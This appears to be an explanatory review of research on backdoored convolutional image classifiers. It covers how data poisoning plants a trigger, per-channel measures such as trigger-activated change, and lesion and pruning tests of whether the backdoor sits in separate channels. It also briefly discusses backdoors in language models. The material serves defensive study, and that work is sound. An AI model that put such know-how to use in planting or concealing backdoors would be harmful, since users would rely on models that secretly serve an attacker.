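# Do convolutional networks handle normal classification and a backdoor trigger in different parts?

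## Channels, backdoors and what would count as specialisation

An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary images correctly, but gives a label chosen by an attacker when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with handwritten digits and American traffic signs. One of its networks classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. Much of the research since then concerns convolutional neural networks, the dominant design in image recognition for most of the 2010s. A common idea in this research is that normal and backdoor behaviour sit in different parts of the network, so a defender could find the backdoor part and remove it. Judging whether this is true requires defining a "part" and deciding what evidence would show that a part has its own function.

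### From image to channels

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that many of the experiments use, each grid is 32 by 32. A convolutional layer slides small filters across this stack. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, from Stanford's CS231n course notes, gives the example of a filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high that extends through all three colours, so it has 75 weights, plus one constant called the bias. At each position, the layer multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values beneath them, then adds up the products and the bias. Each filter produces one new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern the filter matches, such as an edge at some angle or a blotch of colour. Twelve filters produce twelve feature maps, which the next layer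 processes much as the first layer processed the three colours.

A channel is a filter together with its feature map. In backdoor papers, a channel is usually called a neuron, but strictly speaking each cell of the feature map is a neuron, and all the neurons in a channel share one set of weights. After the convolution, the network applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Occasionally a pooling step then shrinks the maps. Channels in deeper layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as wheels or honeycombs.

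Each filter in this design takes input from every channel of the layer below and passes on only a sum. In a worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, one input channel contributes 37 and the other 19, so the output is 56. The same textbook warns against assuming that one channel detects edges and another detects shapes. Training makes the channels useful jointly, so an edge may correspond to a direction in channel space, meaning a particular mixture of several channels. A trigger could also take that form, in which case a search that examines one channel at a time might miss it.

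Most of the networks in question also use batch normalisation, a step between the convolution and the activation function. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Normalization Layers* describes it, the step standardises each feature by the mean and variance of the current minibatch (the small group of images that training processes together) and then applies a learned scale and shift. In a convolutional layer each channel has its own pair, so a channel's value x becomes

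scale × (x − mean) / standard deviation + shift.

After training, batch normalisation uses fixed running averages for the mean and variance, as Kainz's lecture notes *Deep Learning* explain. Each channel's scale therefore controls the strength of its signal, and setting both its scale and shift to zero turns the channel off.

The last hidden layer outputs a single vector of activations, called the penultimate features. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights to get one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The digit classifier of Gu and colleagues had 16 channels in its first convolutional layer, 32 in its second, 512 penultimate features and ten outputs. A trigger can change the label in such a network only by changing those 512 numbers, whatever route it takes through the earlier layers.

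### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the labels in the training set. An attacker can therefore plant a behaviour without choosing any weights. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the label they wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of such attacks, write the objective as the sum of a loss over the clean images and a loss over the poisoned ones. This objective does not assign some of the network's weights to clean images and others to poisoned ones, so any separation of the two behaviours into different channels would arise during training without the objective requiring it.

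The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images relative to the size of the original training set. A low rate keeps the attack hard to notice but makes the backdoor harder to embed, while a high rate can damage the network's performance on normal images.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure the outcome of a backdoor attack. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the attacker wants the network to label triggered images "airplane", the target class. The network labels 940 of the unmodified images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show airplanes, and the network labels 882 of them "airplane", so the attack success rate is 98%. The tester leaves out the 100 real airplanes because a network without a backdoor would label them "airplane" anyway.

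In the single-target digit attacks of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and at most 0.09% of triggered images were not given the attacker's label. Testing on clean images alone could not have exposed the backdoor. Some attacks are untargeted and count any wrong answer as a success. When Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to give triggered signs a random incorrect label, they reported its accuracy on those signs as 1.3%. A success rate from an untargeted attack is not directly comparable with the 98% above.

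The name BadNets now refers to the simplest attack, in which the trigger is a small patch of pixels. Blend lays a second image faintly over the whole picture. WaNet warps the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern. Input-aware attacks use a generator to make a different trigger for each image. Clean-label attacks add triggers to training images without changing their labels, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. A single filter can match a bright patch in one corner more easily than a gentle warp of the whole image, so results from one attack may not carry over to another.

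### Two networks in one

Gu and colleagues explained intuitively why backdoors should be possible by describing two separate networks that receive the same image. One is an ordinary classifier, and the other only detects the trigger. A merging layer outputs the classifier's answer unless the detector finds the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's label.

An attacker can seldom deliver a separate classifier and trigger detector, because the user normally specifies the architecture and the attacker supplies only the weights. Gu and colleagues tested whether a single standard network could behave the same way. Their error rates show that it could, but not how the network does it internally. Training may have divided the network into something like a classifier and a detector, or it may have produced the same answers through small changes spread over every channel. The hypothesis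 to test is that the network is divided, and Gu and colleagues found some early support for it in channels that were active only when the trigger was present.

Even if the picture is right, the two streams have to merge before the network produces a label, so they would use distinct channels only up to some depth and shared machinery after it. The separation should also depend on the type of attack. If every triggered image gets the same label, the backdoor needs only a trigger detector. Gu and colleagues also ran an all-to-all attack, which shifts each digit's label up by one, so that a triggered 3 is labelled 4. Because the attacker's chosen label now depends on the digit, their imagined machine needs a second full classifier with shifted labels, plus a third network to choose between the two classifiers. A real network would probably reuse the channels it already has rather than learn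 to recognise digits twice, so the hypothesis should be weakest for this attack.

### Selectivity, necessity, sufficiency

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which borrows its framework from neuroscience, uses the term "functional specialisation" when a function consistently recruits only a sub-component of a system, and "modularity" when that specialisation is very pronounced. "Recruits" can refer to at least three properties, each with its own test.

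Selectivity means that a channel responds to one kind of input. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) measures it with an index from neuroscience. The index is the difference between a channel's mean activity for the class that excites it most and its mean activity over all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. A channel that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. For a backdoor, the comparison is between images with the trigger and images without it.

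A channel is necessary for an ability if removing the channel harms that ability. The lesion test sets the channel's output to zero and measures clean accuracy and attack success again. If attack success in the example above fell from 98% to 4% while clean accuracy went from 94% to 93%, the channel was a trigger channel, which most papers call a "backdoor neuron". If both measures fell sharply, it was a shared channel. The removal method also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that freezing channels at their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero.

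A channel, or a group of them, is sufficient if it can support the ability alone. A direct test would silence the rest of the layer and check whether the network still assigns triggered images to the target class. This is hard to do cleanly because removing most of a layer puts the network in a state it never encountered in training. Probing is a less disruptive substitute. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, froze a trained network and then trained a separate one to identify a digit from the activity of a single module. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the original network uses it.

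Tests of a channel's selectivity and tests of its importance often disagree. Morcos and colleagues removed channels one at a time from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, and found that removing a selective channel did no more harm than removing an unselective one. In the CIFAR-10 networks, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated, at −0.428. Batch normalisation also made channels less selective and the networks more robust to losing them. In such networks, a channel devoted to a trigger would be somewhat unusual.

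Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy across all classes hides the damage to particular ones. They studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Across the network, a channel's selectivity predicted harm to particular classes fairly well but overall harm poorly. This suggests that the lesion test for backdoors is sensible, because it scores the backdoor separately rather than as part of an average.

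Redundancy can also hide a channel's role. If three channels each carry the trigger signal, removing any one of them may change nothing. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that removing two neurons together often does more harm than the sum of removing each alone. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selectivity may conflict because they rely on removing single units. Removing progressively larger groups is more informative. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten most important channels for a class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40% on average, while removing random channels made a negligible difference.

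A part can also be necessary for one behaviour without being specialised for it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, disabled the transistors in a simulated chip from an early games console one by one. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games tested from starting. A few others were necessary for exactly one game. These transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that one game needed and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Similarly, a channel whose loss abolishes a backdoor might do something generic, such as responding to brightness in a corner of the image that is always dark in clean test images.

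### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a stricter standard for inferring separate parts from damage, called a double dissociation. It requires that damage to one part harm task A and spare task B, and that damage to another part do the reverse. The first result alone is a single dissociation. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example of a double dissociation in reading. One patient could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Separate systems for the two kinds of reading would naturally explain this, though Bullinaria notes that other explanations are possible.

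For backdoors, the first half of the pattern is a lesion that removes the backdoor and leaves clean accuracy intact. That is enough for a defender, but it is weak evidence for two parts, because one of two tasks in a common system may be more fragile. Bullinaria's simulations of networks without modules produced such single dissociations, with regular mappings outlasting irregular ones and frequent items outlasting rare ones. It isn't obvious from this whether a backdoor should be more or less fragile than normal classification. Few mappings are more regular than "this patch means airplane", which should make the backdoor robust, but poisoned images are usually a small minority of the training set, which should make it fragile.

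The second half requires finding other channels whose loss harms clean classification but leaves the backdoor working. Even results that satisfy both halves can be misleading. If the two tasks draw on one shared resource in different ways, light damage may impair one task more and heavy damage the other, even though the network has no separate parts. The two lesions should therefore be of comparable size. Very small networks can also give a false positive, because single neurons in them act as modules. Separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate function either. Béna and Goodman built networks from two modules with sparse connections between them, and found only weak specialisation until the modules were almost completely disconnected.

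A badly damaged classifier may give nearly every image the same label. If that label happens to be the target class (here, airplane), the attack success rate stays close to 100% even though the network no longer detects anything. When a lesion seems to spare the backdoor, researchers therefore also need to measure how often the damaged network labels images without the trigger as airplanes.

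## Which channels respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues found signs of a trigger detector in the first layer of their backdoored digit classifier and in the last convolutional layer of their backdoored traffic-sign classifier.

### Early filters for digits, late units for traffic signs

The digit experiments used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues trained an all-to-all network for each trigger and displayed the weights of its 16 first-layer filters as images. In both networks, some filters appeared dedicated to recognising the trigger. Separate channels seemed least likely in the all-to-all attack, but it still has to detect the trigger. These filters are evidence only about that detection, not about how the network changes the label. The evidence is also only a visual judgement of the weights, since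 Gu and colleagues did not switch the filters off to see whether the backdoor failed.

They inferred that deeper layers would represent the trigger in a small number of units, and checked this on traffic signs. The network was Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in a photograph and then classifies them. It has five shared convolutional layers, with 96 channels in the first and 256 in the last. The training set held 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign.

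This time the first layer had no filters that looked dedicated to the trigger. Gu and colleagues thought this was partly because the signs, and therefore the triggers, appear at many sizes and angles. The digit trigger consists of the same pixels in every image, so one small filter can match it. A sticker that is large in one photograph and tiny in another looks different at the scale of such a filter. The network may instead detect the sticker by combining edges and patches of colour over several layers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Size probably mattered more than angle, because they resized the trigger to fit each sign but lacked the information to tilt it.

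One test measured the difference between each unit's average activation on clean images and on triggered images in the last convolutional layer. Three distinct groups of units were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger left all the other units unaffected. In a network with a fixed target class, units that fire on triggered images may simply represent that class. That can't explain this result, because the network tested was the one that gives triggered signs a random incorrect label. However, because the test used averages, some of these units may still fire on a few clean images.

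### Amplifying the three groups

Gu and colleagues then made the three groups respond more strongly in a network adapted to a new task. They kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored American network and trained new fully connected layers on clean images of five classes of Swedish signs. The attack is untargeted, so lower accuracy on triggered signs means a stronger backdoor. The backdoor partly survived. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish network made from an American one without a backdoor.

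Before the retraining, they multiplied the input weights of the three groups by a factor between 1 and 100. They expected accuracy on triggered signs to fall and accuracy on clean signs to stay much the same.

| Factor | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
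| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Amplifying the groups by a factor of 100 halved accuracy on triggered signs, which is good evidence that the groups influence the output, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 15.5 points. The gap between the two stopped growing at a factor of about 50, so amplification beyond that harmed clean and triggered signs about equally. Some of the earlier fall on triggered signs was presumably general damage too, and scaling up randomly chosen channels for comparison would have shown how much.

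The clean loss is hard to explain if the units respond only to the trigger. If ReLU silences a channel because clean images give it a negative weighted sum, multiplying the weights by any factor leaves it silent, since this only makes the sum more negative. So clean signs must have had some effect on these channels. Perhaps they already activated the channels too weakly to stand out in the averages, or they matched the filters slightly and the bias cancelled the match until the weights grew. The units may have been more exclusive in their original task, because Gu and colleagues identified them on American signs and measured the clean loss on Swedish ones, but "selective" still describes them better than "dedicated".

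### Trigger-activated change

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, turned the comparison of activity with and without the trigger into a score for each channel, called trigger-activated change (TAC). They ran each test image through the network twice, once unmodified and once with the trigger added, and measured how far apart the two feature maps were. TAC is the average distance:

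TAC of channel k = mean over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖

F_k(x) is the channel's feature map for image x, and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger. The double bars stand for the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the trigger changes one cell of the map by 3, another by 4, and no others, the norm is 5. Since δ can be any function of the image, the definition covers warps and image-specific triggers as well as patches.

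Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use the same name for a signed mean difference:

TAC of unit i = mean over images x of [f_i(x + δ) − f_i(x)]

Here f_i is the activation of one unit, and δ is a pattern added to the image. The signed version distinguishes a trigger that excites a unit from one that suppresses it, but opposite changes on different images cancel out. With the norm, they don't cancel, but excitation and suppression look the same. The signed values for a whole layer form a vector. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses this vector in language models to test whether two triggers push the activations in similar directions.

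Suppose a layer has three channels, A, B and C, and pooling has reduced each feature map to one number. The norm of a change is then just its absolute value. With two test images, the results might be:

| Channel | Clean activations | Triggered activations | Changes | Signed mean | Mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 6, 8 | +6, +8 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5, 3 | 2, 6 | −3, +3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 6, 4 | 2, 2 | −4, −2 | −3 | 3 |

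Channel A behaves like the units in the traffic-sign network. Channels B and C are equally sensitive to the trigger when measured by the norm, but their signed means differ because the trigger consistently suppresses C, while its effect on B depends on the image. Searching only for the highest signed values would miss C.

Both formulas require the triggered version of each image. A researcher who planted the backdoor has these images, but a defender who received a suspicious network usually doesn't. TAC is therefore a tool for studying backdoors and for checking a defence's predictions. However, Iwahana and colleagues estimate it for the penultimate features from clean images alone.

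A high TAC doesn't by itself indicate a backdoor, because adding a patch to an image changes some activations in a clean network too. *UNIT* (2024) compares backdoored and clean networks on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, looking at a set of neurons selected as responsible for the backdoor. The trigger sharply raised these neurons' activations in backdoored networks, but in a clean network, the distributions of activations for clean images and images with the BadNets trigger were indistinguishable. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) divides each channel's TAC by that of the corresponding channel in a clean network trained on the same data, so that a trigger doesn't score highly just because it alters the image a lot.

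Raw TAC values are also hard to compare between datasets. Tajalli and colleagues measured the largest TAC in the final convolutional layer of ResNet-18 after BadNets attacks that poisoned 5% of the data. It was 3.90 on CIFAR-10 and 21.34 on Tiny ImageNet, although the attack succeeded on nearly every triggered image in both cases. The difference probably reflects the scale of the activations more than the strength of the backdoor. A subtle trigger can also produce a larger response than a visible one. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's gentle warp produced a TAC of 10.7, compared with 3.90 for the visible BadNets patch.

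### How the response changes with depth

Zheng and colleagues calculated TAC throughout a ResNet-18 they had trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. In some layers, a few channels had far higher values than the rest. This result and those from Gu and colleagues' two networks suggest that searching only one layer could easily miss the channels that respond most selectively to the trigger.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, followed triggered images through the layers of two architectures, using six attacks and two datasets. At each layer, they averaged the features of clean images from the target class. They then measured how close in direction this average was to the features of other images that the network assigned to the class, some clean and some triggered.

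In the second half of the network, the clean images moved towards the typical vector before the triggered images did. The two differed most at what Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer, which was not always the last layer before the classifier. When they used BadNets to attack a network that classifies German traffic signs, the clean and triggered features had become similar again by the end of the feature extractor. This is what one would expect if the network represents the trigger separately for some layers and then converts that representation into evidence for the target class.

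The choice of layer seems to matter in practice. Activation clustering, which examines the last hidden layer, detected 97% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, averaged over the six attacks, but only 25% on the German signs. Jebreel and colleagues' test, which uses the critical layer and its neighbours, detected 98% and 100% respectively. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the layer may not account for the whole improvement.

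*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports a partly similar trend. For most attacks, triggered images resembled the target class less in the 13th and 17th layers than in earlier ones. The exceptions were the input-aware attack and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in the image. Both studies compare the features of whole layers, so they show in which layers triggered images look different, but not which channels are responsible.

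Iwahana and colleagues nevertheless reconstructed TAC in the penultimate features, because the effects of earlier layers accumulate there and directly affect the label. This layer is therefore useful for measuring the trigger's total effect, but less useful for finding channels that respond only to the trigger, because a triggered image's features may by then closely resemble those of an ordinary image from the target class.

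### One channel or several

Some early detection methods assumed that a backdoor depends on a single neuron. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, challenged this assumption with triggers that change a whole face. Four were filters from the photo app FaceApp that made people look older, younger, made up or smiling, and altered between 78% and 88% of each image. The other four were natural expressions: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. They used the filters with a 20-layer network trained to recognise ten celebrities, and the expressions with an adapted version of Inception V3, a much deeper network.

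For each of the eight triggers, a plot of the penultimate units' activations had several peaks. In an earlier experiment, a trigger made of a red circle and a yellow square relied on two neurons. A trigger with several visual components may well activate several units, since each component can excite a different one.

However, a peak shows only that a unit is active on triggered images. Some peaks may belong to units that represent the target person, which would be just as active for that person's ordinary photographs. Sarkar and colleagues did not switch any units off, so they did not find out how many the backdoor needed. The attacks were also less reliable than those on digits. At the higher of two poisoning rates, 60% to 95% of triggered faces received the attacker's label, and each expression had only ten triggered test images.

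A backdoor can occupy a single channel in each layer, but the clearest example, DFBA, was created by modifying the network directly rather than by training it on poisoned data. DFBA was one of ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compared. Its largest TAC in the final convolutional layer on CIFAR-10 was 413, while the other nine attacks had values between 2.1 and 14.3. Averaging over channels can hide even a backdoor this concentrated. When Tajalli and colleagues combined each channel's trigger response with an estimate of its influence on later layers and averaged the result over the layer, DFBA scored 10.2, below the 16.2 of an ordinary BadNets attack.

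### Response and cause

A channel's TAC doesn't measure how the change affects later layers. In the example with three channels, suppose the next layer is the classifier, and that it gives A a weight of 0.1 for the target class and C a weight of −2. The trigger raises A by 7 on average, which adds 0.7 to the target score. It lowers C by 3, which adds 6. C therefore contributes far more to the target score than A, even though A has the highest TAC. Tajalli and colleagues also note that a high-TAC channel need not influence the prediction.

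A channel may also respond to the trigger because the backdoor has already worked. If a late channel normally represents airplanes and the trigger makes the network treat a dog as an airplane, the channel's TAC will be high. Removing the channel might well stop the backdoor, but it would also make the network worse at recognizing real airplanes, so the channel is shared. This can be detected by checking the channel's activity on clean airplane images, but not from TAC alone.

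Class selectivity is also a weak guide to a unit's causal importance, even for single classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy that removing it caused in any class. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training loss to discourage or encourage selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) summarises their finding as showing that selectivity is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance. A trigger is a more uniform pattern than a class of objects, so trigger selectivity might be a better guide to importance, but that would need to be tested separately.

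The most direct recent test with backdoors comes from language models. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a fixed sequence of words makes an English text continue in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into many separate features, to look for features that fired on the trigger but not on control texts. At one layer, the best French and German features both scored 0.946 out of 1 at detecting their triggers. Yet removing the candidate features reduced switching to French by up to 38 percentage points and switching to German by at most 2. Language models have a different architecture from convolutional networks, but the result shows that features can detect a trigger almost perfectly and still have almost no effect on the behaviour.

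In an early test on a convolutional network, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, put a backdoor triggered by a small square into an AlexNet trained on 43 classes of German traffic signs. Some of the 128 units in the last convolutional layer responded strongly to the square. Removing units whose peak activation exceeded a cutoff reduced attack success from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. A stricter cutoff reduced attack success only a little further, to 43.0%, and lowered clean accuracy to 91.4%. The strongly responding units therefore carried part of the backdoor. Either less responsive units carried the rest, or peak activation was a poor guide to which units mattered.

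## What is lost when channels are removed

In Xu and colleagues' traffic-sign network, removing the units that responded most strongly to the trigger weakened the backdoor but also somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Removing any sizeable group of channels does some damage, so removing channels from networks without backdoors provides a useful baseline.

### Lesions in ordinary classifiers

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for specialised groups of channels in ordinary image classifiers. They treated each channel as a node in a graph, linking channels in one version by the size of the weights between them and in another by how strongly their activations were correlated. They then used spectral clustering, which cuts a graph where its links are weak, to divide the channels into 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet.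 They split each cluster by layer and switched off the resulting groups one at a time. As a control, they compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

They summarised the damage with two statistics. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p, where p reflects a group's rank among its 19 random counterparts. The value of p is close to 0 if the group did more damage than all of them and close to 1 if it did less than any of them. Groups no different from random ones would average 0.98. The effect measure compares the amounts of damage. If removing a group lowers accuracy by x points and removing its random counterparts lowers it by μ points on average, the effect measure is 2x / (x + μ). A value of 1 means equal damage, and 1.2 means the group did 50% more damage than its random counterparts.

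The ranges below cover the different ways of clustering each convolutional network.

| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 1.10 to 1.73 | 0.81 to 1.08 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 to 1.56 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66 to 2.54 | 1.06 to 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29 to 1.42 | 0.93 to 0.98 |

In all four networks, more groups than expected ranked among the most damaging to remove. But VGG-16 was the only network where removing the average group consistently did more damage than removing random ones, by roughly 15% to 50%. In the CIFAR-10 network, the average group did less damage than random ones, and only about half as much with one way of clustering. Ordinary training therefore produces some unusually important groups, among many that aren't.

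Hod and colleagues found that the damage was not concentrated on particular classes. The gap between the class that lost the most accuracy and the class that lost the least was, on average, smaller for their groups than for random ones. They also searched for the image that would activate each group most strongly. In the CIFAR-10 network, with channels clustered by activation, these images activated the groups about twice as strongly as the corresponding images activated random groups. The channels in a group therefore seem to share a visual feature rather than a class. A trigger is also a visual feature, so a group of channels that detects one would fit the way an ordinary network is organized.

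An ordinary network that learns two tasks is a closer parallel to a backdoored one. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks on both faces and objects. The networks developed separate systems for the two, although nothing built into them favoured this. They also separated other visual categories to varying degrees.

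The parallel with face and object recognition is limited because faces and objects differ in both their images and their labels. But a picture of a dog with the trigger added is still a picture of a dog, and the attacker's label, "airplane", is one the network also gives to real airplanes. A backdoor could therefore share more channels with normal classification, both in the early layers that process the picture and in the late ones that produce the label.

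### Clean loss change and backdoor loss change

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured the importance of each filter to both tasks. They set all the filter's weights to zero and recorded how much each of two losses rose:

clean loss change = mean L(F without the filter; x, y) − mean L(F; x, y)

backdoor loss change = mean L(F without the filter; δ(x), S(y)) − mean L(F; δ(x), S(y))

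F is the network, L is the loss, and the means are over test images x with correct labels y. δ(x) is x with the trigger added, as in the definition of TAC, and S(y) is the label the attacker wants the network to give δ(x).

Losses can change even when an effect is too small to alter accuracy or attack success. If removing a channel lowers the probability of the target class from 0.98 to 0.60, the network still chooses that class, so the attack success rate doesn't change, but the backdoor loss rises. A channel can therefore have a clearly positive backdoor loss change without being necessary for the attack to succeed. Either loss change can also be negative. For example, when an image of a dog contains the trigger, a channel that detects dogs provides evidence against the attacker's label, so removing it may strengthen the backdoor.

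The following example is invented. Suppose that a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on every clean image and the target class a probability of 0.98 on every triggered one. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so the clean loss is 0.05 and the backdoor loss is 0.02. Removing each of four filters in turn gives these results:

| Filter removed | Probability of correct class, clean images | Probability of target class, triggered images | Clean loss change | Backdoor loss change | Kind of filter |
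|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.28 | Trigger |
| B | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.00 | Clean |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.18 | Shared |
| D | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | Redundant |

Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.46 would sort the four filters this way. Li and colleagues use the same four categories but call trigger filters "backdoor filters" and shared filters "hybrid filters". A and B form a double dissociation.

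A filter that carries the trigger signal may still look redundant when it is removed, if another filter also detects the trigger and can compensate.

The choice of label also affects the result. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calculates the loss on triggered images using the correct label instead of the attacker's. It defines a channel's sensitivity to the backdoor as the loss before the channel is removed minus the loss after. The sign is therefore the reverse of Li and colleagues', but a high value still indicates a channel that matters to the backdoor.

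These two measures can disagree about a shared filter such as C. Removing C lowers the probability of the target class on triggered images to 0.30, so its backdoor loss change is high. But if most of the remaining 0.70 goes to other wrong classes, the probability of the correct class may hardly rise, and the 2022 measure will be close to zero. Removing A would mostly return the probability to the correct class, so both measures would be high. The 2022 measure is closer to what a defender wants, because a network that classifies a triggered stop sign as a yield sign instead of a speed-limit sign is still wrong.

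### ResNet-18 under six attacks

Li and colleagues calculated both loss changes for filters in shallow and deep layers of backdoored ResNet-18 networks. The six attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, an input-aware attack, a clean-label attack and Trojan, which uses a trigger designed to activate particular neurons. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned, each attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was between 91.6% and 94.6%.

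Many filters mattered mainly to one task. Trigger filters also tended to have larger weights than clean filters with the same clean loss change. But removing some filters harmed both clean classification and the backdoor, which contradicts the common assumption in earlier defences that each filter belongs to one task or the other. The evidence therefore supports a division for some filters, but not across the whole network.

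Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the two tasks are separate at a finer scale, with some weights in a shared filter serving the backdoor and others serving clean classification. In the last layers of ResNet-18, a filter has a 3-by-3 grid of weights for each of 512 input channels, or 4,608 weights in all. Li and colleagues use "neuron" for a part of a filter, whereas most backdoor papers use it for a whole channel.

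This finer separation is an assumption of their analysis. They divide the network's parameters into clean, backdoor and shared ones, then drop the shared ones, arguing that the tasks are highly independent because attackers design backdoors not to affect clean performance. But a network could perform well on both tasks using the same weights, just as the same edge detectors help it recognise both cats and dogs. Zeroing whole filters cannot show whether the tasks use different weights within a filter. It would be more informative to zero the weights for one input channel at a time and check whether the backdoor and clean classification depend on different weights.

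Even if the two tasks used separate weights within a filter, they would still share its output channel. If one set of weights detects the trigger and another detects wheels, the next layer receives the sum and can distinguish the trigger from wheels only by using other channels.

Normal classification and the trigger may share units more often in clean-label attacks, because the trigger appears there alongside real features of the target class. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives this kind of explanation for a clean-label backdoor in spiking networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses. Its experiment removed units from the penultimate layer, starting with those least active on clean data, until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. Attack success didn't change in three of the conditions tested. The two largest falls in the others were 25 and 28 percentage points,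 with standard errors of 14 and 27.

According to *Temporal Poisoning*, the backdoor survived because it used units that also contribute to normal classification. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because a unit could be active enough on clean data to escape removal while contributing little to clean accuracy. Removing each surviving unit and measuring the change in loss on both clean and triggered inputs would show whether the unit contributes to both tasks.

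### Removing the most responsive channels first

Tests on single filters miss trigger channels that can substitute for one another, so it helps to remove channels cumulatively. A natural order is by TAC, from highest to lowest. Zheng and colleagues measured TAC in their paper on channel Lipschitzness, but they removed channels using a score calculated from the weights alone. That score correlated strongly with TAC in a BadNets network, so their results are indirect evidence about the effect of removing channels by TAC.

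In each layer, the researchers removed the channels whose score was more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean, and they repeated the test with u from 10 down to 0. As u fell, attack success dropped rapidly to nearly zero, while clean accuracy began to fall only at much lower values of u. This is what we would expect if the highest-scoring channels matter mostly to the backdoor. At u = 3, average attack success over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and average clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%.

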